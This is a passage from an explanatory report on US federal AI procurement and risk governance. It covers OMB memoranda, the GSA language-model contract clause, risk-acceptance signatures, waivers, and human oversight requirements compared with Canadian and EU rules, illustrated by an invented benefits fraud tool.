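The contract must ensure compliance with the minimum practices and let the agency evaluate the system regularly. The vendor must provide enough access and time for an independent evaluation. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but must then monitor them closely and, if practicable, obtain results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. The contract must describe the vendor's testing procedures and may not forbid the agency from sharing the results internally, so the reviewer and the official who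 signs can see them.

Agencies may also choose to require that a new version meet performance standards before it goes live, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one falls short. M-25-22 does not cover common commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, come with additional paperwork. In its memorandum of December 2025, M-26-04, OMB carried out an executive order that requires the models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must request at least these items from the vendor:

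- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

If the agency needs more information, it can ask about content filters, bias tests, the standing instructions given to the model, and changes made by a company other than the developer. Where practicable, it should not force vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. OMB acknowledged that an agency buying through a reseller can get only as much information as the original developer is willing to share.

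An agency can use a model card when documenting data and model quality, but the card describes a general product. A high score on a public benchmark does not show how often the model will misread a disability claim. Agencies do not have to request these documents for AI other than language models, such as a fraud tool built on ordinary statistical scoring, but they must consider whether to apply the same requirements to such tools. OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

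### The GSA contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, wrote a standard clause on language models in 2026. GSA published a draft for comment in June before deciding whether to begin formal rulemaking. In September it issued the final version as a class deviation, a departure from its normal purchasing regulation. The clause took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), it works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule.

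According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It does not cover a contractor's purely internal use, and it overrides conflicting terms of service. Contractors must show compliance partly through attestations from their subcontractors, and must report a material violation within 72 hours.

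Several of the clause's terms could help an agency keep its risk file accurate. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, highlights the government's right to run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users. Testing the deployed system matters because a model can behave differently once a contractor adds instructions, filters and a document search. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for these tests.

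The contractor also has seven calendar days to report a material change that degrades the model's performance or truthfulness or weakens its safeguards. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found. An agency could use this notice to trigger the reassessment it promised in its file. But the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, so the model may already have been worse for some time.

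When a contractor replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. But if another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to notify the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. Zava warned that an evaluation period is of little use to a buyer that has no tests of its own. A benefits agency that had set aside old claims could run them through both versions and compare which claims each one flagged wrongly.

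Industry's main objection was that the June draft made companies responsible for things they could not control. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that GSA received more than 75 comments. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how a third party's system functions, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected to imposing duties on developers who publish their models openly and may never handle government data. A contractors' coalition said its members could not make AI companies disclose as much about a model's intermediate steps as GSA wanted.

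These objections are reasonable, because a reseller cannot describe training data it has never seen. But the impact assessment still has to address the data. If neither the reseller nor the developer will explain it, the agency bears the risk of not knowing, and so do the people whose claims it decides. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft already exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties.

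GSA accepted part of the criticism. As Will reported, the final clause passes the duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and contractors do not have to impose the foreign-control requirements on fully open models. GSA also replaced most references to "unbiased AI principles" with a duty to use reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective.

In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed that change and said the original requirement was unworkable. Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the clause a significant improvement, although an official could still use the duty of accuracy to put political pressure on a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the government could still test models for "unsolicited ideological content",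 a phrase McSherry could not define. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, warned that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the public sector.

Much of this argument was about political neutrality and who bears the contractual burden. GSA designed the clause mainly to protect government data, and its usefulness for impact assessments is largely incidental. An agency buying a high-impact system would still need to negotiate for the information its own assessment requires.

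### The NIST framework and the security approval

Many of the ideas in the risk file also appear in the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST, the federal standards agency, wrote it for any organization that wants to use it. M-25-21 does not mention the framework, but an agency can use it to organize the work. It has four functions:

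| NIST function | What it involves | Where it fits in the risk file |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies and decide who is responsible | The review process and the choice of who signs |
| Map | Describe the purpose, the setting and the people affected | Purpose and benefit, data, potential impacts |
| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | Test results and reassessments |
| Manage | Decide which risks to treat, and whether to go ahead | Mitigation plan and risk acceptance |

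The NIST framework only partly matches the federal impact assessment. Its "map" function includes defining, assessing and documenting the processes for human oversight, so an agency that follows the framework would record the oversight arrangements that the federal assessment leaves out. NIST does not decide how much risk is acceptable either, so the benefits agency could not use the framework to determine whether 4,950 wrongly flagged claimants are too many.

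The authorization to operate is a separate security approval that covers different risks from the impact assessment. M-25-22 requires it before deployment for any AI information system run by an agency or on its behalf, such as by a vendor. Vought defines AI risk as the risk that a decision or action will be wrong, unfair or unlawful because of the AI, which excludes risks to the security and confidentiality of the data used to train the AI or put into it.

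The fraud tool could therefore pass every security check and still wrongly flag 4,950 people, or it could be accurate and fair but leave people's bank details exposed. Staff can use the same system description in both files, but an official cannot treat the security approval as evidence that the tool's flags are correct.

### Evidence on the quality of assessments

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well agencies complete these assessments, because agencies do not have to publish them. An inventory may show that an assessment exists, but not whether it contains any figures or a serious objection from the reviewer. Auditors and OMB can judge the assessments more easily because they can request the documents.

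In 2024, GAO reviewed a related group of AI risk assessments, which federal agencies had written for the Department of Homeland Security about AI in critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport. All the assessments identified uses of AI, but none fully evaluated the level of risk, because none measured both how likely a harm was and how severe it would be. The agencies therefore could not fully match their plans for reducing risk to the risks themselves. GAO recommended that the department improve its guidance.

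Those assessments covered whole sectors of the economy and predate M-25-21, so they do not show how well agencies complete the newer ones. But agencies could easily make the same omission under M-25-21, because Vought did not explicitly require them to estimate likelihood or severity. The benefits agency could fill in the entry for potential impacts by writing that "some honest claimants may experience delays." The official who signed would not know from that sentence whether the tool would delay fifty people or five thousand.

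## Who signs for the risk, and how requirements are waived

After the independent reviewer has commented on the impact assessment, an official must decide whether the agency will use the AI. If the use follows all seven minimum practices, that official's signature is enough. A pilot that skips some practices needs a certification from the Chief AI Officer, and a full deployment that skips any of them needs a waiver.

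| | Risk acceptance | Pilot certification | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | A trained official at the "lowest appropriate level" | The Chief AI Officer | The Chief AI Officer, who may not delegate it |
| Evidence | The impact assessment and the reviewer's comments | None specified | A written risk assessment of the particular system and its context |
| How long it lasts | No set limit | No set limit, but the pilot must be short | Until revoked, with a yearly certification |
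| Who sees it | The agency, and OMB if it asks | The agency, in a central record | OMB within 30 days, and the public in summary |

### What an official accepts by signing

M-25-21 requires "a signature from the individual accepting the risk" but prescribes no wording for the acceptance. The signature can reasonably be treated as a statement that the official received the assessment and the reviewer's comments and accepts the remaining risks, though nobody has to check that the official read the assessment or the comments.

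The signature is not evidence that the AI works well. An official who knew that the fraud tool would wrongly flag 4,950 honest claimants a year could still reasonably sign if payments continued during review. Another official might sign after reading only that the tool is "95% accurate", and the two signatures would look the same in the file.

The signature also does not mean that examiners catch the tool's errors. The assessment does not have to state how often they do, so the official may be assuming that they will. An agency could make the signature more informative by having the official write down exactly what it covers, such as "about 4,950 wrong flags a year, provided that payments continue during review." An auditor could then see what the official knew and which changes would undermine the approval.

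The signature has no expiry date. Agencies must update the assessment periodically, and because risk acceptance is one of its seven parts, a major update should arguably have a new signature. M-25-21 does not explicitly require one, and it has no rule for when the official changes jobs, so a new claims manager could run the fraud tool for years on a predecessor's approval.

### Certifying a pilot

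A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices only if it is small and short, the Chief AI Officer certifies it, people can opt in and out when possible, and it still follows the practices where practicable. Vought also required agencies to track the certifications centrally and give people who can opt out enough notice to make an informed choice.

Vought gave no figures for a pilot's scale or duration, and a small pilot may not reveal much. Suppose the benefits agency tries the fraud tool on 2,000 claims. At the rates in the example, 20 claims would be fraudulent, and the tool would catch 16 of them while wrongly flagging 99 honest claimants. Even if examiners investigated every claim, the 95% confidence interval for the tool's catch rate would run from about 56% to 94%. A larger pilot would give a better estimate but expose more claimants to a tool without the full safeguards.

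Opting out also suits some pilots better than others. An asylum applicant could easily choose a human interpreter over a translation tool. But a fraud pilot that let people opt out would probably lose the claimants it was meant to find, so the agency would have to rely on the words "when possible".

Certifying a pilot takes less paperwork than granting a waiver, because the Chief AI Officer does not have to give written reasons for the certification, report it to OMB or publish it. An agency might therefore be tempted to keep extending a pilot instead of completing the risk file. The officer could prevent this by putting an end date and a maximum number of claims in the certification.

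### When an agency may waive a practice

A Chief AI Officer may waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." For example, a hospital might already rely on an AI alarm that warns of infections. Switching it off until staff complete the impact assessment could endanger patients, so the officer might temporarily waive the assessment on safety grounds. A benefits agency that needed AI to process a surge of claims after a hurricane might argue that the paperwork would impede critical operations. Vought did not define "unacceptable" or "critical", and an officer under pressure could interpret both broadly enough to cover an ordinary backlog.

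Each waiver must rest on a risk assessment of the specific system, so an officer cannot excuse all of an agency's chatbots at once. The officer must consult other relevant officials, reassess the waiver if conditions change significantly, and certify every year that it is still valid. Waivers can be renewed any number of times. The report to OMB must cover the waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence, but the waiver does not need OMB's approval and can take effect before OMB learns of it.

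Agencies can be stricter than this. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives allows its Chief AI Officer to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances."

### The waiver at Los Alamos

Few waivers have become public. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that most agencies did not mention waivers in the inventories available after the April 2026 deadline. The Department of Energy was one of the few using a waiver, for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. In the inventory entry on independent review, the department wrote: "Agency CAIO has waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB."

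The entry is odd because the department classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool did not need an independent review and the department did not have to fill in that part of the entry. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* that a use's impact class determines whether the agency must answer the governance questions.

The department may have granted the waiver first and reclassified the tool later. It did remove two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at another laboratory, Oak Ridge, from the high-impact class in its April inventory. Or someone may have chosen the wrong answer from a list. FedScoop did not report the department's reasons for the waiver. Waiving the review would matter much more for a high-impact use, because the official would sign without any independent comments on the assessment.

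No later waiver seems to have attracted press coverage, although agencies may have published some that nobody reported. In its August 2026 memo on hiring, OPM tells agencies with high-impact hiring tools to follow the minimum practices or request a waiver, and mentions an example of a justification.

An agency can skip several safeguards without a waiver. If its officials decide that appeals are not "appropriate" for a use, they can leave them out without asking the Chief AI Officer. They can also run a pilot or determine that the use is not high-impact. Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that waivers could indicate "how risk management implementation is really going," but they would not show safeguards skipped in these ways.

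### How the IRS assigns the duties

In section 10.24.1 of its manual, issued in February 2026, the IRS (2026) assigned these duties to particular officials and teams. The IRS handles most decisions itself but, as part of the Treasury Department, sends waivers to Treasury's Chief AI Officer.

1. **Choosing the official:** The leaders of a business unit decide who is accountable for the results of a use, generally an executive or manager. That official approves the start of the project.
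2. **Classification:** The accountable official decides whether the use is high-impact. In addition to OMB's fifteen categories, the IRS presumes this of AI that "informs or influences" whether a taxpayer will be audited. If the official decides that a presumed use is not high-impact, the AI Assurance Team reviews that decision and a data and analytics board has the final say.
3. **Independent review:** The AI Assurance Team, which includes privacy, legal and security specialists, checks that the project team has completed the minimum practices.
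4. **Risk acceptance:** The accountable official accepts the risk and approves the use. The project records the official's name and the date in the IRS's internal inventory, and staff can start using the AI.
5. **Pilots:** If a high-impact pilot will skip a minimum practice, the accountable official requests certification. The assurance team advises the board, and the IRS's Chief Data and Analytics Officer certifies the pilot.
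6. **Waivers:** The accountable official drafts the risk assessment, the assurance team and the board review it, and Treasury's Chief AI Officer decides. The accountable official must justify the waiver again every year.

Some of this goes further than OMB requires. M-25-21 does not require a second check on determinations, and a standing team is less likely to depend on the manager who wants the tool than a reviewer picked by that manager would be.

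Responsibility for pilots is less clear. The manual assigns the Chief Data and Analytics Officer to certify them, but also calls the board the "ultimate decision-making body" for certification. The officer co-chairs the board, so the two will often agree, but if a pilot harmed taxpayers, it might be hard to say who had approved it. The IRS may also lack the authority to certify pilots at all, because M-25-21 assigns that task to the agency's Chief AI Officer. The IRS can reasonably argue that Treasury can delegate the task, since Vought explicitly banned delegation only for waivers.

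The IRS must keep documentation on an AI use for the life of the use plus three years, but it can discard test logs once new ones replace them. The signature could therefore outlast the detailed results that supported it. An investigator who asked years later whether the official should have noticed a problem might have only the summary in the impact assessment.

### What security authorizations show about signatures

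Federal officials signed for the security risks of computer systems long before M-25-21. NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official* describes a senior official with the authority to "formally assume responsibility" for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. The NIST security control reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6* requires this official to authorize the system before it starts operating. The agency must then update the authorization at intervals it chooses. Under M-25-21, the person who accepts an AI's risks may be much more junior and has no set date for signing again.

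A senior official's signature does not show that a system is safe. A dispute at the Social Security Administration illustrates this, although it concerned a database rather than an AI tool. Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025) gives the account of the agency's chief data officer, whom the group represents. According to Borges, staff assessed a request in June 2025 for a separately run cloud environment that would hold a copy of the agency's master file of Social Security number applicants. They rated the risk as very high, warned that unauthorized access would have a "catastrophic impact", and advised against using real data.

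In July, the agency's chief information officer signed a provisional authorization to operate. The officer wrote that the business need outweighed the security risk and added, "I accept all risks associated with this implementation and operation." NPR (2025) also saw the staff's risk form and quoted from the authorization.

Bisignano (2025), the agency's commissioner, told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that an internal review had found that the allegation of an unsecured environment was unfounded. Bisignano said that the data was on a secured, continuously monitored server, that the agency had followed its standard process, and that no unauthorized access had occurred.

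The documents show who approved the system and what staff had warned beforehand, but determining whether the server was secure requires technical evidence such as access logs and security tests. The officer's promise to accept "all risks" did not protect the people whose data was in the file, who would have suffered most from a leak. An official who accepts the risks of a fraud tool similarly accepts them on behalf of claimants.

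### What happened to software attestations

OMB's former rule on attestations from software suppliers offers another comparison. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), known as M-22-18, introduced the rule. It led to a standard form from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (CISA, 2024).

The signer stated that "to the best of my knowledge" the company consistently followed the listed practices, such as checking its software for vulnerabilities. Earlier drafts required a chief executive or chief operating officer to sign, but the final form also allowed a designee, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self Attestation Form*. The attestation covered future versions until the company told agencies that its practices had changed.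 Companies could submit an approved outside assessment instead of signing.

When OMB rescinded the rule, Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and objected that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Vought also wrote that the policy had diverted agencies from developing requirements that fit their needs and had neglected insecure hardware. The administration had already withdrawn a plan to write the form into procurement regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Agencies can still choose to use the form.

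Vought cited no data on whether attestation had improved security, but the criticism is plausible. CISA estimated that a company would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete the form, including gathering the information. That is probably too little time to check a large company's practices from scratch, so many signers must have relied on what colleagues told them. A company can also follow every listed practice and still release software with a serious flaw, just as an agency can complete all seven minimum practices for an AI tool that performs badly.

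Even so, the software form had useful features that AI risk acceptance lacks: fixed wording, a list of specific practices, a duty to report changes and a warning about false statements. A supplier that could not attest to a practice had to identify the practice, explain how it was reducing the risk and prepare a plan to fix the problem. OMB also controlled waivers for software, whereas agencies grant their own for AI. To get a software waiver, an agency had to apply to OMB's director with a plan for reducing the risk, and it could receive one only in exceptional circumstances and for a limited time.

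### Arguments for and against relying on signatures

Requiring a signature means someone has to decide to use the AI while it is still possible to refuse. The fraud tool cannot go live just because the vendor has finished installing it. A claims manager who has to sign has a reason to ask where the 95% accuracy figure came from, because investigators will know whom to question if thousands of people are wrongly flagged. Waiting for the reviewer's comments can also slow a hurried launch.

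These benefits depend on the official having the time and authority to refuse. Vought wanted agencies to delegate risk acceptance partly so that "swift action is possible", which may leave officials little time to read the assessments. A manager who signs for several similar tools every month may stop studying the files, especially if earlier tools caused no trouble. An agency could check for this by counting how often officials refuse to sign, send an assessment back or attach conditions. If they never do, their signatures are weak evidence that they considered the risks.

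Delegation can also put the blame on the wrong person. Suppose the agency's leaders announce that the fraud tool will start in June, and the claims manager signs in May. If the tool harms claimants, the file will contain the manager's name but perhaps nothing about the leaders' deadline. The manager may not have chosen the vendor and may be unable to hire more examiners. At the IRS, the leaders of a business unit can decide who is "truly" accountable, so they could name a subordinate. But a deputy secretary far removed from claims work might sign after reading only a one-page summary.

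One solution is to match the rank of the signer to the risk. Social Security's policy, as Borges described it, sent high-risk requests to the chief information officer. Agencies can do the same with AI, because M-25-21 calls for the lowest *appropriate* level, which may be high for a risky use. The claims manager could sign for a fraud tool that only helps examiners choose which claims to review while payments continue. If the tool would suspend payments by itself, an official with the power to delay the launch or pay for more examiners could sign instead. That official might still ignore the staff's warnings, but could not claim to have lacked the authority to act on them.

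## What human oversight must include once the system is in use

The agency finishes testing and its first impact assessment before an official signs to accept the risk and the fraud tool starts flagging real claims. The other five minimum practices apply for as long as the tool runs: monitoring, operator training, human oversight, appeals and feedback. In most of these, people check the AI, but they check different things. Monitoring tracks the tool's performance over thousands of claims, while an appeal reviews one claimant's payment. An agency could do both well and still have nobody able to stop the tool when it goes wrong.

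### Monitoring and training

Vought requires monitoring that can detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the AI, its data or its context. For example, if a hurricane sent hundreds of families to the same few shelters, a tool that had learned to treat shared addresses as suspicious would flag their claims, even though the software had not changed and the families were honest. An examiner working through one claim at a time might miss the jump in flags, but someone comparing this month's flags with last month's would probably notice it.

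M-25-21 calls for testing and "periodic human review" of each use where feasible, but sets no interval and does not specify who should do it. Young's memorandum, M-24-10, required a review at least once a year and after any significant modification. Each review had to include a new test in real conditions and involve an internal authority that had not helped develop or operate the system.

Monitoring should also cover the claims that the tool does not flag, because examiners may never look at them. This is difficult because fraud is rare among them. In the invented example, 200 of the 94,250 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two fraudulent claims. If the tool began to miss twice as much fraud, the sample would contain about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agency would have to check many thousands of claims to be sure,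 or rely on tips and investigations.

Training has to be periodic and specific to the system and how staff use it, so a general online course on AI would not be enough. For the claims examiners, the most useful lesson is probably that about six out of seven flags fall on honest people. An examiner told only that the tool is "95% accurate" will trust a flag much more. Agencies must also assess their operators, which the benefits agency could do by mixing old claims with known outcomes into the examiners' queue. Young required agencies to combat automation bias in their operators. Vought left out that requirement, but an agency can still address the bias under its general duty to manage risks.

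### The clause on human oversight

M-25-21's central requirement is that agencies "must ensure human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases." The memo does not define oversight, intervention or accountability. It does not specify whether a person must look at every case or only at the totals, whether they must do so before or after the AI's output takes effect, or how many cases one person may handle. It also does not explicitly give that person the power to overturn the output.

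The sentence still rules some things out. "Intervention" must mean that somebody can change what happens, so oversight by a manager who gets a monthly chart but cannot suspend the tool would not be enough. "Accountability" suggests that the agency can name the people responsible. Within those limits, the benefits agency could have examiners review every flag or a supervisor check one in fifty, and argue that either was suitable.

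There is a case for such brevity, because OMB's fifteen presumed categories include moving robots, facial recognition and translated interviews, and a detailed rule that suited one of them could be useless or dangerous in another. But Young, who also left the arrangements to agencies, required each agency to identify the decisions and actions that its AI was not permitted to take without additional human oversight. Because agencies also had to document how they carried out the practices, an auditor could have compared those limits with what the system did. Vought kept the word "additional" in the title of the practice but dropped the duty to identify such decisions, so it is no longer clear what the oversight is additional to.

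### Fail-safes and automatic safety mechanisms

A fail-safe limits the harm when the AI goes wrong, and the right one depends on what the AI is used for. If the fraud tool suddenly flags ten times as many claims as usual, the safest response may be to ignore the flags and keep paying until someone investigates. A hospital alarm that loses its data should instead call a nurse.

M-25-21 requires a fail-safe only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". The second condition is odd because an agency could cite a bad practice as a reason to go without a fail-safe. If the benefits agency has always suspended payments on suspicion, its managers might argue that a fail-safe that keeps payments going is inconsistent with that practice. Young required the AI to have a fail-safe, without either condition, wherever a decision needed human oversight and nobody could step in immediately.

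Automatic safety mechanisms, which Vought allowed to act without prior approval, still need oversight. If a gas valve must shut as soon as a system detects a leak, an engineer cannot approve each closure. But people can do much of the oversight beforehand, by choosing the reading at which the valve closes and testing for false alarms. Afterwards, they can investigate each closure and decide when to reopen the valve.

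This reasoning only weakly supports letting a benefits agency's fraud tool suspend payments by itself, even though money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover. A gas leak can kill people within minutes, whereas an examiner can usually look at a claim before the next payment is due. A mistaken suspension can also leave a family unable to pay rent, so acting immediately is not clearly safer.

### Appeals and feedback

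Agencies may adapt an existing process to provide the required human review and appeal, and should avoid unnecessarily burdening the person appealing. Vought did not define how soon a "timely" review must come. A claimant whose payments have stopped may be evicted before a decision that takes three months.

M-25-21 also does not require that someone other than the first examiner hear the appeal. An agency that extends an old process to AI-assisted decisions should check what the appeals officer receives. If the fraud flag is on the first page of the file, it could sway both reviews.

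A low number of appeals is poor evidence that the tool works well. Some people who wrongly lose a payment will miss the deadline or not understand the letter, so the agency needs to look for errors among claimants who never appealed.

Collecting feedback is the least strict of the operating duties. Vought only recommended methods, such as watching people use the system, surveys after a transaction, public hearings and a "Tell Us About Your Experience" sheet. Claimants can't comment on the fraud tool unless they know about it. The best-informed comments would probably come from the examiners, who might be the first to notice that it keeps flagging residents of one apartment building.

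### What changed between the two memoranda

M-24-10 was more specific than M-25-21 about most of these duties.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of each use | At least yearly, with new testing | Periodic, where feasible |
| Decisions the AI may not take alone | The agency must identify them | No such duty |
| Notice to a person harmed by an AI-assisted decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not required |
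| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Public feedback | The agency must consult affected communities | The agency must offer a way to comment, where appropriate |

Dropping the duties on notice and opting out affects some people more than others. The fraud claimant could not have opted out under Young's rules, which made an exception for AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. But the claimant would have been entitled to notice, because Young required agencies to tell people about decisions such as "deeming a transaction fraudulent", how to contact the agency, and any right to appeal.

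Without that notice, a claimant may appeal on the wrong grounds, for example by sending proof of income when the tool had flagged a shared address. Other laws may require the agency to explain why it stopped a payment, but M-25-21 does not require the explanation to mention AI. An agency could tell claimants that software had flagged them but withhold the criteria, which might teach fraudsters what to avoid.

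### Canada's requirement for a human decision

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is more definite. It allows systems at the lower two of its four impact levels to decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, people must be involved at specific points in the process, and "the final decision must be made by a human."

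Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The November 2024 draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement that a human make the final decision. It added that people must review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness at the upper levels, and be able to override the system at every level. Departments would also have to record overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and use them to correct problems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the human final decision as a current requirement, citing the 2023 version of the directive.

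The questionnaire that sets a system's level has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026. A system reaches the third level at 51% of the maximum risk score, but the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score if the department scores at least 80% on the safeguard questions. A risk score of 58% would then drop to about 49%, which puts the system at the second level, where the 2023 text does not require a human decision. Good safeguards can therefore replace the human decision in borderline cases.

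Canada's rules are also harder to avoid by pointing to a human reviewer. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists estimating the probability of fraud among the uses covered, and the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision. A US agency can argue that the same tool is exempt from the minimum practices because its output is not a principal basis for the decision. But Canada's coverage also has gaps. For example, the directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency.

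### The EU's requirement for a power to override

By contrast, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to override a high-risk system but not that a person be present, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. M-25-21 has a comparable training requirement but does not mention the overseer's authority.

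*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 oversight differs in structure from having a person in the decision chain. Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an older provision, as requiring a human in the loop because it restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". On this reading of Article 14, the fraud tool could in principle act first if a supervisor could reverse its actions, but Canada's rule for the upper levels would not allow this.

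*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes the European Commission's draft guidelines, open for consultation until June 2026. Under these guidelines, a reviewer who cannot in fact overturn a system's output does not make the system less risky, so it stays in the high-risk class.

These EU duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force in July, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include employment decisions and credit scoring. The date for AI covered by Annex I, on product safety, is 2 August 2028. The American clause is much vaguer, but agencies already have to comply with it.

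### Conditions for an effective review

A person with the formal power to reject the AI's output may never use that power. European and British data protection bodies have described the working conditions a reviewer needs. Their advice does not bind US agencies, but most of it would apply just as well to a claims office.

Human review needs to happen before a payment is suspended, because a later review cannot undo the days without money. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes "human involvement" from "human intervention" in *What are the ADM safeguards?* Involvement is a person's part in making the decision, while intervention is a review that someone can request after a machine has decided alone. If the fraud tool's flag can stop a payment, the tool needs human involvement, and offering an appeal is not a substitute.

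The reviewer also needs more than the tool's conclusion. If the screen shows only "87% risk", an examiner can do little except agree or guess. If it shows that a shared address raised the score, the examiner can check whether the address is an apartment building. July 2025 guidance from the Dutch regulator requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond those the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. For a claim, that could mean reading a landlord's letter that the tool never processed.

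Oversight also depends on which cases a person reviews. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a recruiter using a scoring tool, and says a person must consider every candidate, not just the high scorers. Low scorers lose out in hiring, whereas people with high scores lose out with the fraud tool, so examiners should not skip the most suspicious-looking claims on the assumption that the tool must be right about them.

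The person overseeing the system must have both expertise and authority. A claims examiner may know enough to see that a flag is wrong but need approval to clear it from a supervisor who may never open the file. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists expertise, the power to override, and the ability to act "without fear of repercussions" among the conditions for effective oversight.

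That last condition is easy to neglect. If an examiner clears a flagged claim that turns out to be fraudulent, the mistake is visible, traceable to the examiner and has a known dollar amount, but an examiner who upholds a wrong flag may never learn of it unless the claimant appeals. Agreeing with the tool is therefore safer for the examiner. The agency could reduce this pressure with two protections that M-25-21 does not contain: checking a sample of upheld flags as well as cleared ones, and not counting a reasonable decision against an examiner when it proves wrong.

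EDPS (2026) advises lighter oversight for less risky uses and more formal, fail-safe processes for risky ones, with clear documentation in every case. A tool that can stop someone's income needs the stricter oversight.

### Staffing the fraud tool

The impact assessment in the invented example allowed 30 minutes for each flag. Suppose the agency is short of examiners and cuts this to 20 minutes, while a second agency with the same tool and number of claims allows three minutes.

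| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per year | 5,750 | 5,750 |
| Time per flag | 20 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Hours per year | About 1,900 | About 290 |
| Staff needed | Roughly one full-time employee | A little over an hour each working day |

Both agencies could truthfully attest that a trained person reviews every flag. M-25-21 does not require either to record how long a review takes. In 20 minutes, an examiner can read the file and perhaps telephone an employer. Three minutes might be enough to spot a mistyped account number, but is hardly enough to find out why two families share an address. If the second agency's impact assessment specified half-hour reviews, its official may have accepted a different risk from the one the agency now faces.

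The outcomes would be more informative than the hours. Only 800 of the 5,750 flags are correct, so perfect examiners would reject about 86% of them. If the second agency's examiners upheld half the flags, they would uphold at least 2,075 against honest claimants. Even a rejection rate of 86% would not prove that the examiners had rejected the right flags. The agency could calculate all this from its test results and a count of rejected flags.

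An agency that can't hire can still give examiners more time per claim by flagging fewer claims. With the stricter threshold described earlier, the tool would flag 1,590 claims a year, and the second agency's 290 hours would allow about 11 minutes for each. The tool would also miss 200 more frauds. Managers may find that harder to defend than short reviews, because missed fraud costs the agency money, while much of the harm from a hasty review falls on claimants.

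### The dispute over staffing

Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026. But Will reported that he would let AI agents run without a person only if the agency had a very good risk management framework, had analyzed its networks and had a buffer zone to protect them. Limited privileges and continuous monitoring would replace much of the oversight that people could no longer provide.

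This is partly compatible with how Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection defended human involvement. Limited privileges reduce the damage an agent can do, and an official can bear the responsibility Phogat insisted on without approving each of the system's actions.

Rojas's proposal makes most sense for the computer networks it concerned. An agent that can only read security logs can't delete anything, so a person doesn't need to approve every step. The nearest equivalent for the fraud tool would be to let it sort the examiners' queue but not touch payments. This would prevent automatic suspensions, but someone would still have to decide whether each flagged claimant was honest. Monitoring might show that flags had doubled since last month, but not which ones were wrong.

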